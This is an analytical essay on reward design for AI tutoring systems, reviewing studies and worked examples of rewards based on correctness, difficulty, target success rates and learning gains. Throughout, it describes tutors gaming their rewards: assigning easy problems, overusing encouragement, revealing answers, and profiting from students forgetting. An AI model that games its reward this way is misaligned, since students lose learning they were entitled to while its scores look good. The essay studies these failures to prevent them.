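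The students learned less from the tutor with the engagement reward than from the one with the mastery reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, struggling students' average mastery across the 27 concepts rose by 0.011 with the engagement reward, about 21% less than the 0.014 gain with the mastery reward. Advanced students gained 0.013 with the engagement reward, about 38% less than the 0.021 with the mastery reward. But the gains were small under every reward, and they varied a lot between runs with the engagement reward. Even with the mastery reward, advanced students passed the study's mastery threshold of 0.7 on only one concept.

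Olukola and Rahimi also propose a single number for comparing such tutors, the Reward Hacking Severity Index. They multiply how often a tutor breaks three rules by its total reward, as a share of the highest total that any version earned. The rules require enough progress, enough mental effort, and engagement that does not exceed mastery by too much. The index is 0.645 for the engagement reward, 0.317 for the mixed reward and 0.105 for the mastery reward.

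The mixed reward cuts this index in half, but almost all of the improvement comes from the tutor's lower total reward. The measure of broken rules falls only from 0.645 with the engagement reward to 0.606 with the mixed one. The two tutors are therefore close in how often they waste a student's time, which is what matters to the student.

The simulation differs from Brunskill's case in both the reward and the behavior. The researchers also assumed that encouragement teaches nothing, which they call a worst case because real encouragement may help struggling students keep going. So we can't use the study to estimate how much time real tutors waste on encouragement. But it does show that adding learning to the reward may not be enough to stop a tutor from overusing an action that scores well and teaches nothing.

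### A reward for correct quiz answers, without the collapse

*PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026), a work-in-progress paper for the American Society for Engineering Education, describes a simulated tutor that can teach new material, quiz the student or review earlier material. The tutor earns 1 point for each correct quiz answer and loses 0.2 for each wrong one. It also loses 1 point for every step and earns a bonus of 500 when the student masters all the concepts. The lesson ends when the student has mastered them or after 100 steps.

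Hallmark compared two versions of this tutor that have different amounts of detail about the student's knowledge. They brought the student to mastery in an average of 25.25 and 26.14 steps, compared with 37.33 for a fixed cycle of teaching, quizzing and reviewing. Quizzes made up 36.1% and 38.6% of their actions, compared with a third in the fixed cycle. Hallmark calls this a quiz-dominant policy and attributes it to the immediate reward for correct answers.

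But the difference is small, and the trained tutors' lessons were shorter, so the percentages work out to fewer quizzes per lesson, about 9 or 10 compared with about 12 for the fixed cycle. The trained tutors saved time by cutting all three activities, though they cut teaching and reviewing more than quizzing.

The mastery bonus also strongly rewards this tutor for moving on. At the discount factor of 0.9 that Hallmark used, a bonus of 500 that is 25 steps away is worth about 36 points now. Adding one more step lowers that value by 3.6 points, which is more than the tutor can gain from a correct quiz answer, and the loss grows as the student gets closer to mastery. Asking easy questions indefinitely would therefore lower the tutor's total reward, so the study is better seen as an example of how a large bonus for mastery can outweigh a small reward for correct answers.

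Hallmark's main concern is forgetting. The simulated student never forgets, so the tutor has no long-term reason to assign review, whereas real students need review to retain what they learn. A tutor trained this way might well give real students too little review, but the simulation can't measure that harm.

Some of the study's figures are also hard to explain, which is another reason to give it little weight. A tutor that chose actions at random averaged exactly 37.33 steps in each of the ten runs, the same as the fixed cycle. The trained tutors' average total reward was about 125, although a 25-step lesson that ended with the bonus should earn well over 450.

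### Games and tutors with real users

Lomas, Forlizzi, Brunskill and colleagues (2016), in *Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem*, used bandit algorithms to choose among designs for an educational game. A bandit algorithm shifts players towards the designs that are scoring best on a chosen metric while the experiment is running, whereas an ordinary experiment gives each design a fixed share of the players until the end.

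In two experiments, the team compared bandit algorithms with random assignment. The algorithms could explore many designs quickly and assigned fewer players to poorly performing ones. The team concluded that people had to stay involved to make sure the algorithm was optimizing the right metric. The algorithm's speed makes this more important, because if the metric favors a design that teaches little, the algorithm will quickly move players to it.

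These experiments are closer to practice than the simulations because real people played the game. But the algorithms chose a design for the game rather than the next problem for each student. The conclusion about metrics is a warning about how such systems can go wrong, not a measurement of lost learning.

Whether an algorithm would favor an easy game depends on the metric and on how players respond to difficulty. Some evidence suggests that it would if the metric is engagement. Lomas, Patel and colleagues varied the challenge in an online math game to test the common belief that players are most engaged when a game is moderately hard. Their two experiments had about 10,000 and 70,000 players. In *Design Fellow at UC San Diego*, Lomas summarizes his experiments, which involved more than 100,000 people in all, and reports that moderate difficulty did not improve motivation. He suggests that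 novelty and suspense may explain why people enjoy a challenge.

Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2023) found a stronger effect in a commercial game. Lowering the difficulty increased immediate engagement, long-term retention and spending. Rewarding an algorithm for any of these outcomes would favor making the game easier. The comparison with tutoring is loose, because the game was not meant to teach. If players enjoy an easier game more, both they and the company may be better off. But an educational game made easier for the same reason could keep its players while teaching them less.

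In 2000, Joseph Beck, Beverly Woolf and Carole Beal described ADVISOR, an early tutor that they trained with a reward for reducing the time students took per problem. A tutor could reduce that time by giving better help or by assigning easier problems. Suppose an easy problem takes 30 seconds and a hard one takes 60. If a tutor switches from equal numbers of each to 80% easy problems, the average time falls from 45 seconds to 36, a reduction of 20%, although no student has become faster. A shorter average time is therefore good evidence of better teaching only if the comparison uses problems of equal difficulty.

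### Activity without learning in the records of two platforms

*MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) analyzed two public datasets from learning platforms, each covering far more students than any of these experiments. One comes from Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese platform, and covers 72,758 students and 16.2 million interactions. The other, XES3G5M, comes from a Chinese math tutoring platform and covers 14,453 students and 5.1 million interactions. Students were engaged but showed no corresponding gain in mastery in 26.5% of interactions on Junyi Academy (about 4.3 million) and 3.1% in XES3G5M (about 160,000).

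Olukola and Rahimi take this as confirmation that students on real platforms can be engaged without learning. That conclusion is reasonable, but the percentages don't establish that a tutor's reward was the cause, because they don't show why students were working on those problems. A student might have chosen the problem, a teacher might have assigned it, or the platform might have followed a fixed order.

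Good teaching also includes some activity that produces no measured gain. A student who reviews a skill they already know may show no gain because they have little left to learn, but the review can still be worthwhile if it prevents forgetting. A tutor that had learned to assign mostly easy problems would also produce many interactions without a measured gain, so its records would look similar to those of useful review.

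Hard problems can also produce interactions without an apparent gain, because a measure based on students' answers can miss learning. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, for example, a wrong answer can lower the estimate of what a student knows even if the student has just learned the skill from that problem. A tutor that assigned harder problems could therefore have more of these interactions even if its students were learning more.

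The rate on Junyi Academy is more than eight times the rate in XES3G5M, but this gap is also hard to interpret because the two datasets differ in their students, their material and how students came to work on each problem. To find out whether a reward was responsible, researchers would need to randomly assign students on the same platform to tutors trained on different rewards. They would also need to measure learning with a separate test, since a tutor may have learned to raise its own estimate of mastery.

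## First position: keep rewarding correct answers, adjusted for difficulty

Correct answers are hard to replace as a reward. Every problem produces a result immediately and with no extra work, and the program observes that result directly instead of estimating it. According to *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2013), when a tutor has no model of what the student knows, the correctness of answers is the only way to estimate learning. Designers can keep these advantages by changing which correct answers count, or how much they count.

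Correct answers also make it easier to find out which actions work. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) studied a tutor that chooses what help to give after a wrong answer in free online science courses. For each of 1,336 biology questions, it compared the most and least effective kinds of help. Success on the student's second attempt differed by 0.230 on average, with a variance of 0.221. An estimate of the student's ability over the whole session differed by 0.302, but with a variance of 3.621. The number of students needed to detect a difference is roughly proportional to the variance divided by the square of the difference. That ratio is 4.2 for second attempts and 39.7 for ability, so the tutor would need more than nine times as much data to learn which help raises ability. Across all six courses, statistical tests detected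 differences in second-attempt success for 70.5% of questions, but differences in ability for only 11.0%.

Correctness is less useful when students can keep trying until they succeed. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a Python programming tutor that let students resubmit their code as often as they liked but required working code before they could move on. Every finished problem ended in a correct answer, and first attempts rarely succeeded, often because of syntax errors, so the researchers could not learn much about a student's understanding from either the final answer or the first attempt. They instead had a language model count how many meaningfully different attempts each student made.

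### Weighting correct answers by difficulty

The most direct adjustment is to give the tutor more reward for correct answers to harder problems. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, proposed a reward of

a − a_min for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one,

where a is the problem's difficulty in the Rasch model and a_min is the difficulty of the easiest problem in the bank. The easiest problem always earns nothing, so a tutor that assigned only that problem would get the lowest possible total.

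Suppose the easiest problem has a difficulty of −3.7 and the student has an ability of 0. If the tutor assigns a problem of difficulty −3, it gets a reward of 0.7 when the student answers correctly, which happens 95% of the time, so the average reward is 0.67. For a problem of difficulty 2, the reward is 5.7, but the student solves it only 12% of the time, so the average is 0.68. For a problem of difficulty −0.7, the reward is 3 and the student solves it 67% of the time, so the average is 2, much higher than for the other two.

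We can work out the best difficulty for any student. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the expected reward is (a − a_min)p. Making the problem slightly harder raises the reward for a correct answer, which adds p per unit of difficulty. It also makes a correct answer less likely. In the Rasch model, p falls by p(1 − p) per unit of difficulty, so the tutor loses (a − a_min)p(1 − p). At the best difficulty, a*, the gain and the loss are equal:

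p = (a* − a_min)p(1 − p).

Dividing by p and rearranging gives

p = 1 − 1/(a* − a_min).

Because p depends on a*, both values have to be computed numerically. The easiest problem in RoboMission, a set of programming problems, has a difficulty of −3.70. For a student of ability 0, the best difficulty is then −0.70 and the success rate is 67%. In the 2009 data from the learning platform ASSISTments, the easiest problem has a difficulty of −1.29, so the best difficulty for the same student is 0.39 and the success rate is only 40%.

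In this calculation, the success rate depends heavily on the easiest problem in the bank, although Girard and colleagues describe the reward as an incentive to assign the hardest problem a student can still solve. Adding a single problem of difficulty −3.70 to the ASSISTments 2009 bank would raise this student's success rate from 40% to 67%, even though the tutor would never assign it to them. When cleaning that dataset, the researchers kept only the 8,000 most frequently attempted problems. If this removed an unusually easy problem, it would lower the success rate for every student.

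The success rate also depends on the student's ability. When a_min is the difficulty of RoboMission's easiest problem, a student of ability 2 gets problems they solve 78% of the time, while a student of ability −2 gets problems they solve only 46% of the time. A designer could raise both rates by subtracting a number lower than a_min, but would then be choosing the success rates indirectly.

### What the offline results show

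No student has used the policies that Girard and colleagues trained. The researchers used records of students on existing systems to estimate how much reward the policies would earn. They estimated how likely each system was to assign a given difficulty to a student of a given ability, and gave more weight to records in which the new policy was more likely than the original system to make the same choice. For example, if the original system assigned a certain difficulty 10% of the time and the new policy would assign it 30% of the time, those records count three times as much. The researchers trained the policies on records from 80% of the students and tested them on records from the other 20%.

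The table gives the results for the best of four learned policies on each dataset. The success rates come from the formula above, for a student of ability 0.

| Dataset | Students | Easiest problem | Success rate at the best difficulty | Average reward, original system | Average reward, learned policy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMission | 20,556 | −3.70 | 67% | 1.98 | 2.43 | 22% |
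| ASSISTments 2015 | 14,567 | −1.76 | 47% | 0.88 | 1.09 | 24% |
| ASSISTments 2009 | 4,066 | −1.29 | 40% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 7% |
| Pix (digital skills) | 100,000 | −4.75 | 73% | 2.17 | 3.02 | 39% |

The smallest improvement came from ASSISTments 2009, where the Rasch model also fits the data worst. The model predicts that a policy that always aimed for the best difficulty would earn 0.79. The estimate from the students' actual answers was 0.54, less than the original system earned. Girard and colleagues conclude that the records do not support the gains the model predicts from harder problems. Real students might therefore succeed even less often than the 40% in the table.

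All of these figures measure the reward, so a 39% increase on Pix does not mean students would learn 39% more. Girard and colleagues state that the reward measures success at a well-matched difficulty rather than learning gains. Their method also treats each student's ability as fixed and estimates it from the student's complete record. A tutor in use would have to assume each new student has average ability and revise the estimate after every answer, so its early choices would be less accurate.

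Weighting by difficulty does not solve the two-skill case either. In a lesson of 20 problems, the average student gets 15.7 right if they are all addition and 11.9 right if they are all subtraction. If a correct subtraction answer earns more than 1.32 times as much as a correct addition answer, the tutor gets more reward from assigning only subtraction than from assigning only addition. No fixed plan that mixes the skills beats the better of these two, because the expected reward for each skill still rises with practice and the result of Heidari and colleagues still applies, so the weighting only changes which skill the tutor drills. With Girard and colleagues' reward, addition would earn nothing if it were the easiest problem, and the tutor would assign subtraction even to a student who almost always got it wrong.

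The weighting also doesn't stop a tutor from giving away answers. If the same program chose the problems and helped the student solve them, it would get the most reward by assigning the hardest problem in the bank and revealing the solution.

### Aiming for a chosen success rate

A designer can instead decide how often students should succeed and reward the tutor for staying close to that rate. But some obvious versions of this reward fail.

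Suppose the target success rate is 70%. Each answer is scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and the tutor's reward is 1 minus the distance between that score and 0.7. A correct answer earns 0.7 and a wrong one earns 0.3. If the student answers correctly with probability p, the average reward is 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest when the student always succeeds, so the tutor goes back to assigning the easiest problems.

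Scoring answers in batches of ten creates a different loophole. If the target is seven correct answers, ten problems that the student has a 70% chance of solving will often produce six or eight. The tutor comes closest to the target by assigning seven problems that the student always gets right and three that they never get right, which produces exactly seven every time.

A reward based on the predicted chance of success for each problem avoids both of these failures. One possible formula is

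reward = exp(−(p − p*)² / (2σ²)),

where p is the predicted chance of a correct answer, p* is the target and σ sets how quickly the reward falls away from it. With a target of 70% and σ = 0.1, a problem with a 70% chance of success earns 1, one with an 80% chance earns 0.61, and one with a 95% chance earns 0.04. In the Rasch model, a 70% chance of success corresponds to a problem 0.85 below the student's ability. As the student improves, the tutor has to assign harder problems to keep earning the full reward.

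This version is less simple than rewarding correct answers alone, because the reward is now an estimate and may be wrong. But the estimate can take little computation. *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023) describes how learning platforms can use the Elo system, which originated in chess. The system gives each student and each exercise a rating, and uses the difference between the two to estimate the chance of a correct answer, with the same kind of formula as the Rasch model. After each answer, it adjusts both ratings, by more if the result was unexpected.

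A target success rate works best when the bank has problems at every level of difficulty. In the two-skill case, a student who has mastered addition gets 90% of addition problems right and 20% of subtraction problems. With a 70% target, the tutor never moves on to subtraction, because 90% is closer to the target than 20% is. It would switch only if the target were below 55%.

*IB-GRPO* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a reward with the same shape as the formula above to train a language model that recommends sequences of concepts to practice. The reward uses each concept's difficulty, defined as the share of all students who answer it wrongly, instead of the individual student's chance of success. A sequence earns more reward the closer its concepts are, on average, to a target difficulty that depends on the student's proficiency. The other three training objectives were improvement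 on a test, the length of the sequence and its variety. The students were simulated.

Chung and colleagues rewarded their Python tutor for choosing whichever of four difficulty levels matched the student's progress. The tutor estimates how many meaningful attempts the student currently needs to solve a standard problem, and the fewest the student will eventually need. The matching level is easy until the gap between these two numbers shrinks to 60% of its starting size, then medium until 40%, hard until 20%, and very hard after that. The tutor earns 1 for choosing the matching level and loses 0.25 for each level it is off.

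In a five-month randomized trial with 770 high school students, those who used this tutor scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without AI help than those who got a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. The trial supports the system as a whole, but it did not compare this reward with another one.

Chung and colleagues set their targets, the 60%, 40% and 20% thresholds, by hand, using data from a small pilot study. They acknowledge that setting the pace this way takes a lot of human expertise. Wang and colleagues took their targets from past sequences in which students of similar proficiency gained more than 90% of the points still available to them on a test. This requires less judgment, but it can only find difficulty levels that the earlier sequences included. It also assumes that the difficulty helped produce the good results, though the students may have done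 well for other reasons.

The right target also depends on the purpose. *Analytics of Adaptive Online Testing in Practice Over a Decade* (2025) explains that adaptive tests match each question to the test taker's estimated ability, so the chance of a correct answer approaches 50%. In the Rasch model, such a question gives about five times as much information about ability as one the test taker has a 95% chance of answering correctly. That is a good reason to choose 50% for a test, but not necessarily for practice, where the aim is to help the student learn.

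A designer can set a target for help as well as for problems. In *UCO* (2025), a language-model tutor can offer five levels of help. The method finds the level at which the student is most likely to answer correctly, then sets the target one level lower so that the student still does some of the work. This gives the tutor less incentive to reveal the answer than a reward for success alone would.

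A tutor that keeps problems close to a target difficulty may have trouble finding out whether that target is right. *E-Gotsky* (2019) describes a system that skips exercises it predicts will be too easy. It warns that this could become a problem once all students use the system, because they would see only exercises of moderate difficulty. Their answers would provide little evidence about how students respond to easier or harder ones.

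### Scoring questions the tutor did not choose

The tutor can't raise its score by picking easy questions if something else picks the questions. In the system that Schmucker and colleagues studied, run by the nonprofit CK-12 Foundation, one program selects questions that match the student's estimated ability. If the student answers wrongly, a second program, the tutor, chooses what help to give, if any, and the student tries the same question again. The help can be a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of important words, the first letter of the answer, or the removal of one wrong option.

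The tutor's reward is

0.4 × (1 if the second attempt is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.6 × (estimated ability).

The ability estimate uses the student's first answers to all the questions in the session and accounts for the questions' difficulty. The tutor learns a separate policy for each question, so it only compares different kinds of help on the same question. Second attempts do not affect which question comes next, because the other program uses only first answers. The tutor therefore cannot increase its reward by steering students towards easy questions.

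The tutor could still raise its score by giving away part of the answer. The trained policy gave the first letter for about 32% of the biology questions that asked students to fill in a blank or write a short answer. It removed a wrong option for 27% of multiple-choice questions. A student who has already picked one wrong option out of four has a one in three chance of guessing correctly, and removing another wrong option raises this to one in two. These choices do not prove that the tutor was exploiting its reward, since a first letter might help a student recall a word they half know. For every type of question, the tutor most often gave paragraphs from the lesson.

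The ability part of the reward should discourage help that is useful only for the current question. But ability estimates are so noisy that Schmucker and colleagues added a rule. For each question, the program finds the help with the highest combined reward and the help with the highest second-attempt success. It uses the first only if a statistical test shows its combined reward is significantly higher; otherwise it uses the second. Since differences in ability were detectable for only about 11% of questions, second-attempt success probably determined most of the tutor's choices.

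One biology question about monotopic proteins illustrates the problem. After reading a paragraph about membrane proteins, 77% of students got the question right on their second attempt, and their average ability estimate for the session was 0.09. After a hint that "mono-" means single, only 69% got it right, but their average ability estimate was higher, at 0.20. The combined reward was 0.394 for the hint and 0.363 for the paragraph, each with a margin of error of about 0.08. That difference is too small to pass the test, so the program would choose the paragraph, even though the hint may have taught students more.

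Schmucker and colleagues compared policies trained on different rewards for 178 biology questions with detectable differences in ability. Their offline results suggest that the choice of reward matters for some questions but makes little difference on average.

| Policy | Correct second attempts | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Random help | 50.1% | 0.146 |
| Rewarded for second attempts | 67.2% | 0.250 |
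| Rewarded for ability | 60.6% | 0.332 |
| Combined reward | 63.7% | 0.332 |

Rewarding only second attempts produced the most correct answers but less improvement in ability. Across all 1,336 biology questions, however, the three trained policies led to nearly the same estimated ability, between 0.101 and 0.105, compared with 0.058 for random help.

The researchers then tested the trained tutor in more than 166,000 live practice sessions, randomly assigning each to the trained tutor or to random help. The trained tutor did better on average in all six courses. Correct second attempts rose by 4 to 10 percentage points, and estimated ability rose by 0.05 to 0.19, though in physics the gain in ability was within the margin of error. In biology, the share of sessions in which students reached the goal of ten correct answers rose from 67.6% to 71.2%.

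This is good evidence that a tutor can improve students' practice while correct answers remain central to its reward. But the live test compared the tutor with random help, not with a tutor trained on a different reward. It also measured results within the same session, mostly on fact-recall questions, so it does not show how much students remembered later.

The same idea can work for a tutor that chooses the problems, as long as its reward comes from a different set of questions, because assigning an easy problem does not make that set easier. *Representation Learning of Auxiliary Concepts for Improved Student Modeling and Exercise Recommendation* (2025) uses as its reward the share of all questions in a dataset that the student can answer at each step.

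In the two-skill case, suppose the set contains equal numbers of addition and subtraction questions. After 20 addition problems, the average student could answer about 55% of the set. After seven addition and thirteen subtraction problems, the student could answer about 78%. The tutor would therefore end the lesson with a higher score if it taught both skills.

A real student can't answer the whole set after every problem. A simulation can calculate the result, but a tutor with real students has to predict it or test a small sample. For example, the tutor could make every fifth problem a random question from the course and score only those answers. A lesson of 20 problems would then include 16 for practice and four for scoring. Four answers give little information about one student, so the tutor would have to combine results from many students to learn which problems help.

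## Second position: reward gains in knowledge

A designer can reward the tutor for the change in what the student knows, rather than for correct answers. The tutor then gets no reward for a problem that teaches nothing, whether the student gets it right or wrong. *A Bandit-Based Approach to Educational Recommender Systems* (De Kerpel, Thuy and Benoit, 2026) uses this kind of reward, partly because rewarding correct answers can favor easy exercises.

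With a gain reward, the designer also does not have to choose a target success rate or a weight for hard problems, because the reward is highest at whatever difficulty teaches the student most.

### Why gains add up to final knowledge

Write K₀ for the expected number of skills the student knows at the start and Kₜ for the number after problem t. The tutor's reward for problem t is Kₜ − Kₜ₋₁. Over a lesson of n problems, the total is

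(K₁ − K₀) + (K₂ − K₁) + … + (Kₙ − Kₙ₋₁) = Kₙ − K₀.

When the rewards are added up, every knowledge value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The tutor can't change the student's starting knowledge, K₀, so it earns the highest total by leaving the student with the most knowledge at the end. This still works if students forget, as long as the tutor loses reward when they do.

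In the 20-problem lesson, the first addition problem has a 0.3 chance of teaching addition, so its expected gain is 0.3 of a skill. The gain falls by 30% with each further addition problem, because the student may already have learned addition. By the fifth, it is 0.07, below the 0.1 for a first subtraction problem. The tutor therefore assigns four addition problems, then four subtraction problems, and then mixes the two. In total, it assigns 7 addition and 13 subtraction problems, and the student ends up knowing 1.66 skills on average, compared with one skill under a reward for correct answers.

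The tutor can find this lesson without planning ahead, by always picking the skill that offers the larger gain right now. This works because each problem on a skill adds less than the one before. No other plan chosen in advance leaves the student knowing more at any point in the lesson, so this one is best for every discount factor. Planning matters more when one skill prepares the student for another. If the reward counted only subtraction, and students could learn subtraction only after addition, a tutor that considered only the next problem would get no reward for starting with addition.

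The student's answers also become useful. A tutor that knew when the student had learned addition could switch to subtraction immediately, and the student would finish with 1.82 skills on average. A real tutor can only guess at that moment from the answers, but it can still achieve part of the improvement.

### Adding gains to another reward

Rewarding learning gains is closely related to reward shaping, a reinforcement learning technique in which a designer adds extra rewards to help a program learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied this technique in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The danger is that the program will learn to collect the extra rewards at the expense of its original goal.

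Klassen (2016) gives an example from 1998 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on that paper. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles near the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, and collected the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

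To prevent this, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), known as its potential, and sets the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ at

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The bicycle now loses as much reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding toward it. If Φ is the student's knowledge and the discount factor γ is 1, the extra reward is the learning gain. Ng and his co-authors proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which policies are best. The proof relies on the same cancellation. In an endless course, the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount.

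That is reassuring when the gains supplement another reward, but a problem when they are the only reward. Every policy then earns −Φ(s₀), so one that teaches earns no more than one that doesn't. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the student learns one skill from the first problem. The tutor earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. On each later problem the student's knowledge stays at 1, so the tutor earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. The discounted total of these losses is −0.9, which cancels the gain and leaves the tutor with 0, the same as a tutor that never teaches anything.

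Designers can avoid this by leaving γ out of the gain and rewarding the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A skill learned from the first problem is then worth 1, and a skill learned from the tenth is worth 0.39, so the tutor has a reason to teach and to do it early. They can also end the lesson after a fixed number of problems and let the tutor keep what it has earned. (The theorem itself requires the potential at the end of a course to be the same whatever the student knows, which would take the gains back.)

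*Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) adds gains to another reward. Its tutor teaches other programs and loses 1 point per step until the student reaches a set level of performance. This rewards fast teaching, but the tutor gets the same −1 after a useful step as after a useless one. The reward therefore also includes the change in the student's performance at each step. Every course ends at or just above the set level, so the gains add almost the same total whichever route the tutor takes, but they give the tutor much earlier feedback on which steps helped.

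In one experiment, the tutor chose starting positions for a program learning to cross a grid of four rooms. In another, it chose practice goals for a simulated robot arm. The researchers measured the area under the student's learning curve, which is larger when the student learns faster or ends up performing better. Adding gains raised this area from 20.3 to 26.5 in the four rooms and from 16.5 to 34.6 with the robot arm.

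Lewandowski and colleagues also point out that the best policy is different if the reward is the student's level of performance after each step instead of the change in performance. The tutor then aims for high performance throughout the course, not just to reach the set level quickly.

### Measuring gains with tests

All of this assumes that the tutor can measure how much the student has learned. The most direct way is to test the student before and after the lesson, and the difference in scores can then be the tutor's reward. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, by Zainal Azhar, Segal and Gal, describes an earlier system by Bassen and colleagues that used this reward to choose the order of learning material. Training it on people would have required too many participants, so Bassen and colleagues used a simulated student based on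 Bayesian knowledge tracing.

A tutor would need so many people because chance strongly affects scores on short tests. Suppose a student would get 60% of all possible questions right before a lesson and 70% after it. On two ten-question tests, the measured gain would average 10 percentage points, but chance alone would give it a standard deviation of about 21 points. Researchers would need about 280 students with each tutor to have an 80% chance of detecting that one tutor's average gain is 5 points higher than another's, even if all the students were otherwise identical.

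The reward also arrives late. A tutor that makes 20 choices between addition and subtraction can produce more than a million different lessons, and each student provides one reward for one of them. If the gain is large, the tutor can't determine which of the 20 problems contributed to it.

Some researchers divide the gain by the room the student had to improve:

normalized gain = (post-test − pre-test) / (100 − pre-test).

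Normalized gain makes up for the fact that students who start with high scores can't gain many points, but it exaggerates small changes in their scores. A student who goes from 40 to 60 has a normalized gain of 0.33. One who goes from 90 to 95 has a gain of 0.5, although that is only one more correct answer on a 20-question test. A drop from 90 to 85 gives −0.5. The formula is undefined for a student with a perfect pre-test score.

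Dividing by a fixed number doesn't change which lesson is best for any one student, but it matters when a tutor learns a single policy from many students. Each point gained by the student who started at 90 counts six times as much as a point gained by the one who started at 40, including points gained by luck. The tutor will therefore lean towards lessons that seem to help the students who need help least.

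Students may also put little effort into the pre-test. A student who could answer 60% of the questions but clicks through them and gets 30% will appear to gain 30 points just by trying harder the second time. Because the pre-test comes before any of the tutor's choices, this mostly adds noise to the reward. But if the tutor also decided when to test, it could raise its reward by giving the first test when the student was tired.

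Gains may also not last. Suppose one lesson raises scores by 30 points on a same-day test but only 10 points on a test a month later, while another raises them by 20 points and 15 points on the same tests. A tutor rewarded for same-day gains will choose the first lesson. A delayed test, like the one Atkinson used for German vocabulary, would favor the second, but the tutor would have to wait a month for its reward.

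A tutor can even earn more by making the student forget, if its reward leaves out what is forgotten between tests. Suppose a tutor gives a vocabulary test every morning and afternoon, and earns a point for each word gained during the day. On Monday it teaches ten words in a way that makes the student forget six overnight. It teaches those six again on Tuesday, the student forgets them again, and this repeats through Friday. By Friday afternoon the tutor has earned 10 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 34 points, and the student knows ten words. A tutor that taught five new words a day so that the student remembered them all would earn only 25 points, but the student would know 25 words. Like the bicycle, the first tutor is rewarded repeatedly for the same progress because its losses aren't counted. Subtracting the overnight losses removes the incentive, because the totals become 10 and 25.

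### Estimating gains after every answer

Knowledge tracing updates an estimate of the student's knowledge after every answer, so the tutor can be rewarded for each change in that estimate without waiting for a test. De Kerpel and colleagues did this with records of middle-school math practice from the ASSISTments platform. Their tutor recommends exercises using information about the student, including past performance, signs of boredom or frustration, and a state test score. Its average reward on the held-out records was 0.198, 15.2% more than a version that ignored this information. No student has practiced with the tutor, and the reward comes from the same model that defines a gain, so the figure doesn't show how much anyone would learn.

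The researchers also removed every interaction in which the estimate did not rise, to focus on exercises that had demonstrably helped. This filtering hides an exercise's failures. For example, an exercise that raises the estimate by 0.4 half the time and lowers it by 0.3 the other half has an average gain of 0.05, but after the filtering its average gain appears to be 0.4. It would therefore look twice as good as an exercise that always raises the estimate by 0.2, even though that exercise's true average gain is four times as large.

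Chen, Saeedvand and Lai (2023), in *Adaptive Learning Path Navigation Based on Knowledge Tracing and Reinforcement Learning*, combined estimated gains with something like normalization. Their measure of knowledge is the student's average predicted chance of success over all the exercises in the system. The main part of the reward is the gain in this average divided by the distance that remains to a goal, so that progress counts for more as it gets harder. With a goal of 0.9, a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 is worth 0.01/0.39, or about 0.03, while a rise from 0.87 to 0.88 is worth 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. (The researchers also multiply by the number of exercises, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

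Unlike the pre-test score, this distance changes after every exercise, so gains and losses no longer cancel. If the student slips from 0.88 to 0.87, the tutor loses 0.01/0.03, or 0.33. When the student recovers, the tutor earns 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. The tutor has gained 0.17, although the student is back at 0.88. A separate penalty for repeating exercises makes this harder to exploit, but the division still rewards the tutor when a student slips and recovers.

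### False gains from easy problems

The most serious weakness of estimated gains brings back the original problem. Suppose the estimate that a student knows a skill is 0.5, with a guess probability of 0.2 and a slip probability of 0.1. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45/0.55 = 0.82.

But suppose this particular problem is so easy that 80% of students without the skill get it right. The correct calculation is then

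0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45/0.85 = 0.53.

A correct answer to an easy problem is very weak evidence that the student knows the skill, because nearly everyone gets the problem right. Standard knowledge tracing uses the same guess probability for every problem on a skill, so it still raises the estimated probability of mastery to 0.82. Even if the student learned nothing, the tutor receives a reward of 0.32 when it should receive 0.03.

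Wrong answers don't offset this, because easy problems produce few of them. The table shows the average change in the estimate for three problems on the same skill, when the model assumes a guess probability of 0.2 and a slip probability of 0.1 for all three. Half of the students know the skill, and nobody learns from the problems.

| Problem | Success rate with the skill | Success rate without it | Overall success rate | Average change in the estimate |
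|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model assumes | 90% | 20% | 55% | 0 |
| Very easy | 90% | 80% | 85% | +0.21 |
| Very hard | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | −0.16 |

A problem with a 0.1 chance of teaching the skill would raise these students' actual knowledge by 0.05 on average, since half of them already have the skill. The tutor's reward for the very easy problem is four times as large, even though that problem teaches nothing.

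When the knowledge estimate is 0.5, the tutor gains 0.32 for each correct answer and loses 0.39 for each wrong one. This is Brunskill's reward with different numbers. Among problems on the same skill, the tutor will choose the one that students are most likely to get right, just as it would if correct answers were rewarded directly. Chen and colleagues noticed a related problem: the estimated gain after a correct answer was nearly always positive, which made it hard to identify the exercises that helped most in the long run. They had their tutor compare each exercise with the average result expected from the student's current state, but this doesn't correct an estimate that is too high.

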